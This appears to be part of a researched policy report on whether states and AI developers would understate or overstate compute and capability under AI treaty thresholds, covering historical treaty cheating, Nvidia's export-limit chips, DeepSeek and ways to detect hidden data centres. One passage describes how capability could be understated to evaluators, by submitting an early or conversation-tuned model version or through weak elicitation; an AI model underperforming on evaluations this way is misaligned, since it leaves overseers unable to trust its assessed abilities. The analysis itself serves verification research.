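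The United States was more open about its aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. It listed them at 33,000 tons, the treaty maximum, although they displaced about 36,000. It disclosed in a footnote that the figure excluded the weight of protection against air and submarine attack, for which the treaty allowed an extra 3,000 tons on rebuilt ships. It was debatable whether that clause applied to these carriers, but other navies could see what the Americans had excluded.

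### Missiles that stop just short of 300 km

Several missiles have advertised ranges slightly below 300 km. BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had a range of 290 km. Russia offered the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of up to 280 km, according to Army Technology.

The designers of the BrahMos missile probably limited its range to 290 km because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting states. Its members apply their strictest controls to missiles that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. The Indian defence institute IDSA (2023) writes that the designers "deliberately capped" the range because Russia belonged to the regime and India did not. IDSA adds that Russia would have violated the regime by helping with a longer-range missile, though "violated" is a strong word for a voluntary commitment.

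India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, and a longer-range version of the BrahMos missile followed. In *After long development plan, BrahMos comes into its own*, Shukla reports a test against a target more than 400 km away, and the defence publisher Janes (2022) puts the range of the extended air-launched version at 450 to 500 km. Export versions stayed at 290 km, according to the Washington think tank CSIS.

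This looks like bunching, but two missiles are too few for a statistical test. A proper test would cover every missile offered for export, including those with ranges of 150 or 310 km, and would show whether the cluster appeared only after the regime began in 1987. It would also account for designers who copied older missiles of about that range.

The evidence for BrahMos mainly suggests real restraint. The missile's range increased once the limit no longer applied to India, as one would expect if the designers had restricted it. However, the increase would look much the same if the original missile could always fly further than advertised. Outsiders rarely see an exported missile fly to its maximum range, and a buyer has no reason to complain if it exceeds its stated range.

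Range also depends on the payload and the flight path, so a seller can choose conditions that give a low figure. The United States raised this problem over China's M-11 missile, which had an advertised range of about 280 km with a heavy warhead but could fly further with a lighter one. In 1994 China agreed to judge exports by a missile's "inherent capability", meaning how far it could carry a 500 kg payload, whatever range the seller advertised.

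The later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. In 2019 Russia displayed a cruise missile, the 9M729, and gave its range as 480 km. The United States said that Russia had tested it well beyond 500 km, and its NATO allies agreed that the missile broke the treaty. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty that August. The United States did not publish enough intelligence for outsiders to settle the question, so this case is less certain than those of the warships, whose true weights appear in naval records.

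### Concealment that nobody discovered

These cases came to light because something went wrong for the state involved or because a rival chose to disclose them. Without the explosion, *Gorizia*'s official tonnage might have gone unchallenged until the treaty expired. A government that detects cheating may also keep quiet to protect its spies, so the case stays out of the public record even though the concealment failed.

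This problem affects the naval record less because historians can now compare declared weights with the navies' own documents. All seven of Italy's heavy cruisers exceeded 10,000 tons, so understating was normal for that group and not limited to *Gorizia*, the ship that needed a dry dock.

Nobody can make the same count for the small quantities protocol, because the old version prevented the IAEA from carrying out even ordinary inspections. Iraq was subject to those inspections, and the agency still failed to detect its secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Most states with the old protocol probably had nothing to hide, but that judgement rests on their lack of a nuclear industry, since inspectors could not check their declarations.

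## Why a state might understate its AI compute or capability

No treaty in force has capability tiers, which would give the same obligations to all states or developers whose AI compute or capability falls in the same range. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about limits of this kind. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance.

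Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump also says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents left their disputes over AI chips unresolved and expect to meet again in December.

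### Draft treaties and their thresholds

Researchers and campaigners, rather than governments, have written the proposed AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. The most detailed of these is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other three are by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah and colleagues.

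The proposals measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) and a cluster (a group of linked chips) by its operations per second. The table converts cluster speeds into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, common AI chips that each perform up to 989 trillion operations per second.

| Proposal | Training that needs approval, a licence or monitoring | Banned training | Clusters that need a licence or monitoring | Banned clusters |
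|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²² FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | More than 16 H100s | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁷ | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁷ | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | Above 10²⁵ | None | None |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Owners of clusters of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Training runs between the two thresholds would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list.

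The duties in these drafts apply to training runs and clusters, and every member state faces the same bans. In practice, though, a state without large clusters would have little to declare, and building its first large cluster would bring inspectors. This is more like the small quantities protocol for nuclear material than graduation from aid.

The cluster limit protects the higher training threshold better than the lower one. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to perform 10²². An owner could therefore carry out a run that should have had approval without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

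OpenAI has proposed thresholds based on capability instead. On 30 November 2026 it called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before developers cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One of its suggested measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

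perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gave every correct piece a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gave each a 50 percent chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means a better model. The proposal concerns developers, but a treaty could use the same measure.

### Reasons to understate

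Under the earlier rule, a state understates when the benefit L exceeds the expected penalty p(u)F plus C(u), the harm from looking weaker than it is. In an AI treaty, L would be what the state gains by staying in a lower tier.

Part of that gain is secrecy, because inspectors who check how a state uses its chips may learn about its models, data and code. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that could check a declared use without revealing its content, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them. Until they do, a government might hide a cluster that breaks no rule, such as one that its intelligence agency uses to translate intercepted calls. A rival that found the cluster would have trouble telling whether it was a violation.

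A state in a higher tier would also have to limit its AI training. If its leaders believe that a larger model would bring a decisive military or economic advantage, continuing to train in secret could be worth far more than a cheap loan. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a substantial risk of defection for this reason.

Export controls add another motive. A government whose companies have smuggled in restricted chips can't declare them without admitting the smuggling. It may also want to hide what its companies have achieved with the chips, so that the exporting state doesn't tighten its rules. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

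A government may also fear how a rival would react to an honest declaration. The rival might speed up its own programme or try to sabotage the one it has just learned about. Mistrust can also lead governments to understate what they have, even when both sides start out willing to comply. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Suppose that inspection costs a state 2 units, that obeying the limits while its rival cheats costs another 20, and that the expected penalty for understating is 5. If q is the chance the state gives to its rival cheating,

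L = 2 + 20q

Ignoring C, a state gains by understating once q is above 15 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why good inspections would help, both by raising the chance of exposure and by giving each side less reason to suspect the other.

A small understatement would not keep a state below a fixed compute threshold for long. The compute behind leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A state 20 percent above the threshold would have to hide 17 percent of its compute to appear below it. If its compute also doubled every six months, it would have to hide 79 percent after one year and 95 percent after two.

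Holding compute steady might not keep a state in a lower AI tier either. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, so drafters would have to keep lowering the threshold. To stay below it, a state would soon have to hide entire data centres or training runs. That involves many more witnesses, though small sites are much harder to find than large ones.

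### Reasons to overstate

Most governments currently have more reason to exaggerate their AI compute or capability than to understate it. They want to attract engineers and investment in data centres, and to convince voters that the country is not falling behind. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, although the first stage was to be only 200 megawatts. The announcement was not false, because it described a plan, but a headline about 5 gigawatts makes a country seem to have far more computing power than it is running.

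Deterrence can also give a state a reason to exaggerate. If a government believes that its enemies are less likely to attack a country with advanced military AI, it may hint that unfinished systems already work. A rival might believe this and react as if they did. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could use sanctions and eventually other means to disrupt a dangerous project, so exaggeration could lead them to act against the state.

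A state under export controls has reasons to exaggerate as well as to understate. It can claim that its own chips are nearly as good as foreign ones, to argue that the controls have failed and only reduce the exporter's sales. American officials have the opposite interest. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was building its own. He also said that China was "probably many years behind". He may be right, but he was also defending his government's policy.

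A government can understate its compute and still boast about a powerful model, which looks more impressive the less compute it took. Leaders near an income threshold cannot as easily understate income while boasting about prosperity, so a compute threshold would be more vulnerable to understatement if the chance of exposure were the same.

A capability threshold would remove this freedom, since developers attract customers with high test scores. But capability is easier to understate convincingly than compute. A developer could submit an early version of its model for testing, or a version trained for conversation, which may predict ordinary text less well than the original. Scher and Thiergart list ensuring that evaluators have the right model among the main difficulties. Even if evaluators have the right model, a poor result may only mean that they did not know how to bring out its abilities.

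The incentives would also change over time. If a treaty capped each state's chips at a percentage of its current stock, governments would want to report a large stock before the cap was set, much as the Kigali Amendment rewarded high consumption in the baseline years. Once the cap applied, they would want to report a small stock.

States are likely to keep overstating more often than understating while no treaty exists, and those with little compute are likely to do so even under one. The states whose compliance matters most are the few near the frontier, above all the United States and China. They would also have the strongest motive to understate if a treaty threatened them with intrusive inspections or a halt to training.

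### Companies hold most of the figures

Company records contain much of the information such a treaty needs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

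The owner of a data centre knows how many chips are running and which customers rent them, and the developer knows how long a training run lasted and how well the model performed. A ministry normally knows these things only if it has a legal right to ask. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that even for the planned US-Chinese incident channel, both governments would first need rules that make major companies report serious incidents.

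*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed the EU's AI Act, a former US reporting rule and the United Kingdom's voluntary testing. None included an independent technical way to check whether a developer had reported its training compute accurately or disclosed every relevant run.

A government could unknowingly submit a figure that is far too low by adding up what companies told it. The Chinese government may have been in this position when foam factories were secretly using CFC-11. A government could also choose not to ask companies, which would leave no false document to find.

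A treaty would also have to specify which state compute counts toward. A Chinese developer might rent chips in Malaysia from an American company. The treaty could count those chips toward Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership, or China by use. If it counted chips only by location, a state could stay below a threshold by encouraging its developers to train abroad. Like Ireland when it redrew its regions, the state would not have to falsify any figures.

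### Chips that fit just under export limits

Nvidia has given the clearest response to an AI threshold so far. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with links to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which kept the computing power but reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second.

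A year later the United States dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip handles. For an H100, that is

989 × 16 = 15,824

Nvidia responded with another set of chips.

| Chip for China | What the rule measured | Limit | The chip's value | Original chip |
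|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Link speed (GB per second) | 600 | 400 | A100: 600 |
| H800 | Link speed (GB per second) | 600 | 400 | H100: 900 |
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming card | TPP | 4,800 | 4,707 | RTX 4090: 5,285 |
| H20 | TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | H100: 15,824 |

The H20 was 1.3 percent below the limit for chips of its type, and the gaming card was 1.9 percent below its limit. Both are much closer than any government could expect to bring its national income to IDA's cutoff, because engineers choose a chip's speed, while exchange rates can change a country's measured income unexpectedly.

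These chips, like the BrahMos missile's 290 km range, are examples of real restraint, because Nvidia sold slower products and described them accurately. However, it improved features that the rule did not measure. The H20 had more memory than the original H100 and could read it faster, which made it good at running finished models, though it was poor at training new ones.

American officials kept changing the rules in response. In April 2025 they required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. They later relaxed the rules, and by November 2026 Chinese companies could buy the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, if the seller had a licence. A treaty among rivals could not adapt this quickly if every change needed the consent of the states it affected.

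### Thresholds in European and American law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met.

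The developer can accept the figure and still dispute the classification by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also decide on its own initiative to put a model that falls below the threshold in the same class, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ may still face those duties.

Developers estimate the compute themselves. The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. If the true figure were 1.2 × 10²⁵, an estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴ would be within that margin but below the threshold. The developer is supposed to use its best judgement, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that the developer had chosen its method to get a low figure.

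Nobody seems to have tested whether models bunch below 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but developers have reasons to build cheaper models other than staying under the threshold. Many companies no longer publish their training compute, so researchers would have to rely on outside estimates, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

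The United States has had two such rules, and neither lasted. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also covered clusters with fast internal links that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The second rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers by political trust rather than capability. Eighteen allies could import AI chips without a national cap, and most other countries could import roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes remained largely barred. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

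A country could not have reached a better tier by reporting fewer chips, so the rule gave countries little reason to understate how many they had. Poland objected to being in the middle tier and wanted to move to the top one because it had better terms. But a buyer might have gained from splitting its orders, since purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards a country's cap. The rule ended before anyone could see whether buyers would do this.

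### DeepSeek's disputed compute

DeepSeek is the best-known case in which outsiders have accused an AI developer of understating its compute. In December 2024, the Chinese company reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which came to $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but much of the later coverage left that out.

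Outsiders can check whether the hours are plausible. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six operations by the number of parameters active at once and by the number of pieces of text:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This works out to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip over 2.788 million chip-hours. An H800 can reach 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for much of the work. The chips would have had to run at no more than about a third of their maximum speed, which is realistic. The calculation still relies on DeepSeek's own figures for the model's size and the amount of training text, although anyone can check the size because DeepSeek published the model.

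The accusations mostly concern DeepSeek's total stock of chips rather than the number it used to train V3. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s made for China. That could be true even if DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 of them, because it would have needed many more for failed experiments, other models and users' requests.

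In a more serious allegation, a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the export ban and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. The official published no evidence. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that a shortage of advanced chips was its main problem. His statement is consistent with limited access, but a company with smuggled chips might also say this.

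The claim about the V3 run is therefore credible, but the size and legality of DeepSeek's total chip stock remain unsettled. Publishing a low number made the company look brilliant and avoided drawing attention to any banned chips, but these motives are not evidence that the number was false. The Chinese government made no declaration about DeepSeek's chips, so we can't tell from this case whether a state would understate them.

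### Companies that declare a crossing or change the rule

Some companies have announced that they crossed a threshold when they could have kept quiet. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its own safety rules (*Path to Astra*). It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI lost some business as a result, but the decision also advertised a very capable model. OpenAI began releasing a restricted version two days after the announcement.

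OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month for safety and security work. It has since published its progress on perplexity, although competitors could learn from it, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep a cautious developer from losing ground to its rivals. This argument is a reason to doubt that companies will keep declaring every crossing if the commercial cost rises.

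A company that writes its own rule can also weaken the consequence of crossing a threshold, so that it does not need to dispute a model's capabilities to avoid a pause. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, but its new policy of February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

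Anthropic has still chosen to slow down since then. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The same day, he proposed American legislation with mandatory safety thresholds and independent evaluators inside companies. He rejected a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Many officials in Washington would probably give the same reason for refusing a strict treaty, and officials in Beijing could say much the same about the United States.

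### How far companies resemble states

Nvidia quickly designed chips to stay within a published limit, and a state-owned chipmaker could do the same. Under the EU's rules, even a regulator with legal powers over a developer starts from the developer's own estimate. An international inspectorate would face the same difficulty with less authority, since it could not search an office or fine a company without a government's help.

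How companies behave is weak evidence of whether governments would lie about their AI compute or capability. A secret military programme has no customers to impress, so it doesn't have to show what its models can do, as a commercial developer does. A government can also imprison an official who reveals a hidden data centre, whereas a company's employees can leave and criticise it in public. A state may also order its companies to conceal their chips, or force them to disclose chips they would rather hide.

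A company that misleads a regulator risks a fine and damage to its reputation, while a state caught breaking an AI treaty might face sanctions or provoke its rivals into abandoning the agreement. That could make a government more careful than a company, unless the government believed its survival depended on winning. Saudi Arabia's years under the old nuclear protocol are a closer parallel for how governments behave.

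## How far hidden compute and capability could be detected

Outsiders could probably find a very large undeclared AI data centre, but they could easily miss a small one. Proving that a state had understated what its models can do would be harder still. These are engineering estimates, and none of the main studies reports a field trial in which inspectors searched for a deliberately hidden site.

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten divided the enforcement of an AI treaty into three problems:

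- keeping known data centres from breaking the rules
- making sure that every new chip goes to a known data centre
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They sorted the measures in eight treaty proposals under these headings and asked how small a facility could get before each measure stopped working. They think inspectors could control known chips even in small clusters, because inspectors could cut the power to the building as a last resort. New chips are also manageable, because only a few companies can make them. Finding undeclared chips becomes impractical first as facilities shrink, because small ones look like ordinary buildings.

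### The size at which a data centre stands out

The study measures facilities in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $300 million and draw about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and cost $9 billion.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that facilities nobody tries to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They can't rule out that a state could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

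Heat is the main clue to hidden compute, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A 10-megawatt site might occupy 2,000 square metres, and it needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of that size. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The cooling equipment at a site with a tenth of the computing power looks much like that of a hospital or a hotel.

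The figure of 10,000 depends on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of these was 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities than this program could.

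Searching a whole country would also produce many false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one in every thousand of five million buildings, inspectors would have 5,000 innocent ones to check. Electricity records could shorten the list, but factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and inspectors would need the utilities' cooperation. The number of candidates also rises steeply as the minimum size falls. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

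How much a missed site matters depends on what the treaty bans. The table shows how long an undeclared cluster would need to complete a training run of a given size, assuming its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations | Detectable if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | No distinctive signs |
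| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Yes |

If a treaty set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, inspectors could largely ignore an isolated site with 1,000 chips, because it would need 80 years to exceed the limit. With the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose, the same site could do so in a month, so inspectors would have to detect much smaller facilities.

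Epoch AI's public search, which covered only large sites, has located the buildings that hold about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. (Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, gives 15 percent as the share still missing, which seems to reverse the figure.) 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Even when Epoch AI understands a site well, it may not know who uses the chips, which would be a serious gap if a treaty counted compute towards the user's country.

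Satellite images are more useful for finding an undeclared building than for checking the figures for a declared one. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which are often incomplete. But Jacobs reports that estimates of capacity from cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two. If a site appeared to hold 60,000 chips, the true number could be from 30,000 to 120,000, so the images would be unlikely to expose a state that declared 50,000 chips when it had 60,000.

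### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that a determined state could probably hide 5,000. Their view is more pessimistic than the estimate of 10,000, mainly because they assume a wealthy government is trying to avoid detection. Because small sites are hard to find, they would rather track chips from the factory onwards.

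The supply chain for advanced AI chips is narrow enough that inspectors could plausibly track them. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines those factories need, and three companies make the specialised memory. If inspectors recorded every new chip, a state could hide only the chips it already had when the treaty began. Those chips would become outdated while declared data centres received better ones.

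Detection is weakest for chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even after further tracing, about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each. To rule out even one such cluster from sales records alone, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.05 percent of the world's advanced AI chips.

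Developers are also learning to train a single model across several data centres, so inspectors may have to look for groups of small sites that together exceed the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a network of very small sites would be noticed, because it would need tens of thousands of them and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI, the research institute behind Scher and Thiergart's report, wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

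The arithmetic supports MIRI's argument. If a network had 20,000 sites, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of being reported, the probability of at least one report would be 86 percent. With 20 larger sites and the same chance at each, it would be 0.2 percent. Witnesses are therefore a good safeguard against a network of tiny sites, but a much weaker one against a few medium-sized sites with carefully chosen staff.

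### False reports about declared data centres

A state can also declare a data centre and misreport what happens inside it. Baker and colleagues therefore break verification into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

- The state really did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no undeclared centres that are large enough to matter.

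A state that wanted to cheat would violate whichever of these claims inspectors checked least well. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation of each of three claims but only a 30 percent chance of finding an undeclared centre, their chance of catching a cheating state would be roughly 30 percent, and better monitoring of declared centres would not raise it.

Small violations can also add up. Suppose a treaty covers any project that uses at least 4,000 chips for several months, and inspectors ignore anything smaller. A state could have 3,000 chips doing unreported work in declared centres and another 3,000 at an undeclared site. Neither would reach the limit, but together they would amount to a 6,000-chip project.

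In a footnote, Baker and colleagues suggest adding a margin, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the level that matters. If that level is 4,000 chips, inspectors would look for 2,000 unreported chips in declared centres and for undeclared sites of 2,000 chips. They should detect both parts of the 6,000-chip project. At most, just under 2,000 chips could go undetected in each place, for a total below 4,000. If the treaty had to guard against three separate kinds of violation, each limit would have to be a third of 4,000, or about 1,333 chips.

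A margin of 2,000 chips works only if inspectors can measure that precisely. It is 2 percent of the total for a country with 100,000 declared chips, but only 0.2 percent for a country with a million. Devices that monitor chips from outside, such as power meters, have limited precision and are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of unreported use. A margin that is adequate for a minor AI power could therefore be too small to measure in the United States or China.

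The study proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance. But layers that rely on people may fail together, because a small and loyal team might neither report a violation nor admit it in an interview.

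Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so states could introduce them soonest. Building a leading model also takes many people, each of whom is a potential witness. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a secret project might need fewer people, and AI systems that take over engineering work would reduce the number further.

The technical layers would take longer. Chips now in use already have some of the necessary security features, but researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated similar features in other products. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify an agreement with confidence if engineers first solve a long list of open problems.

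### How much political will the studies assume

Scher and Thiergart assume strong commitment among the major powers, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. With that commitment, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres and counting chips, whereas secure chips that report their own location are at least two years away. Neither the United States nor China has shown such commitment.

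Baker and colleagues assume that a state has agreed to inspections but may still use all its resources to cheat. They largely leave out how to persuade states to join and what to do when one breaks the rules. They suggest that a near miss or an AI-assisted terrorist attack might make rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, though they acknowledge that these may stop a treaty from working before technical limits do. They also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

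All three estimates are therefore closer to what willing governments could achieve than to what today's governments would permit. If a state refused all access, its rivals would have to rely on satellites, spies and trade records. But they would see the refusal, and it would make them suspicious.

The 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban show how much can depend on inspectors' access. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

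The article argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. An AI treaty would require the same kind of judgement. Engineers might estimate that inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of missing a 10,000-chip site, but they can't decide whether a government should accept that risk.

War on the Rocks considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting how powerful the models could become. A state would have less to gain by understating its compute, since an honest declaration would not stop its work. The state would still have to give up secrecy, which it might refuse to do if it expected its lead to be decisive.

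### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

A fixed compute threshold also weakens as algorithms improve. At the rate in a 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, about threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. If a treaty kept its limit at 10²⁵, then after two years a state could stay below the limit and build a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty began. It would not have to understate anything.

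If the drafters lowered the threshold to keep up, inspectors would need to detect smaller sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents takes about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations. If the threshold fell to 10²⁴ after roughly two years, a cluster of 1,000 could reach it in about a month, and satellites would probably not detect a cluster that small.

Chips are becoming more energy-efficient too, by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Together with better algorithms, this cuts the power needed for a given capability almost fivefold each year. A project that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need about 21 megawatts next year and 4 megawatts the year after, well below the size Clymer's program could reliably recognise.

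The power needed for a given amount of computing is falling. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site, for example, will have 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while the power for its computers rises only from 237 to 395 megawatts. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 to 0.44 kilowatts, so ten megawatts of computing equipment would provide nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of about 8,000. Because outsiders detect sites by their heat and electricity use, the estimate that they can detect sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents may soon be too optimistic.

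These rates may change. Algorithmic progress is hard to measure, and it could speed up if AI systems did more of the research. Even if progress were half as fast on a logarithmic scale, a fixed threshold would take only twice as long to become obsolete.

One counterargument is that the developers with the most compute also benefit from better algorithms, so they tend to stay ahead. If a treaty aims to prevent one country from gaining a sudden lead, inspectors can concentrate on the largest data centres. That focus doesn't help if the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because smaller developers will eventually reach it. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can prevent such violations indefinitely, and see it mainly as a way to gain time to build defences.

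### Test scores that depend on the test

A treaty could avoid the efficiency problem by basing its thresholds on capability. But the same model can score differently under different test conditions, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

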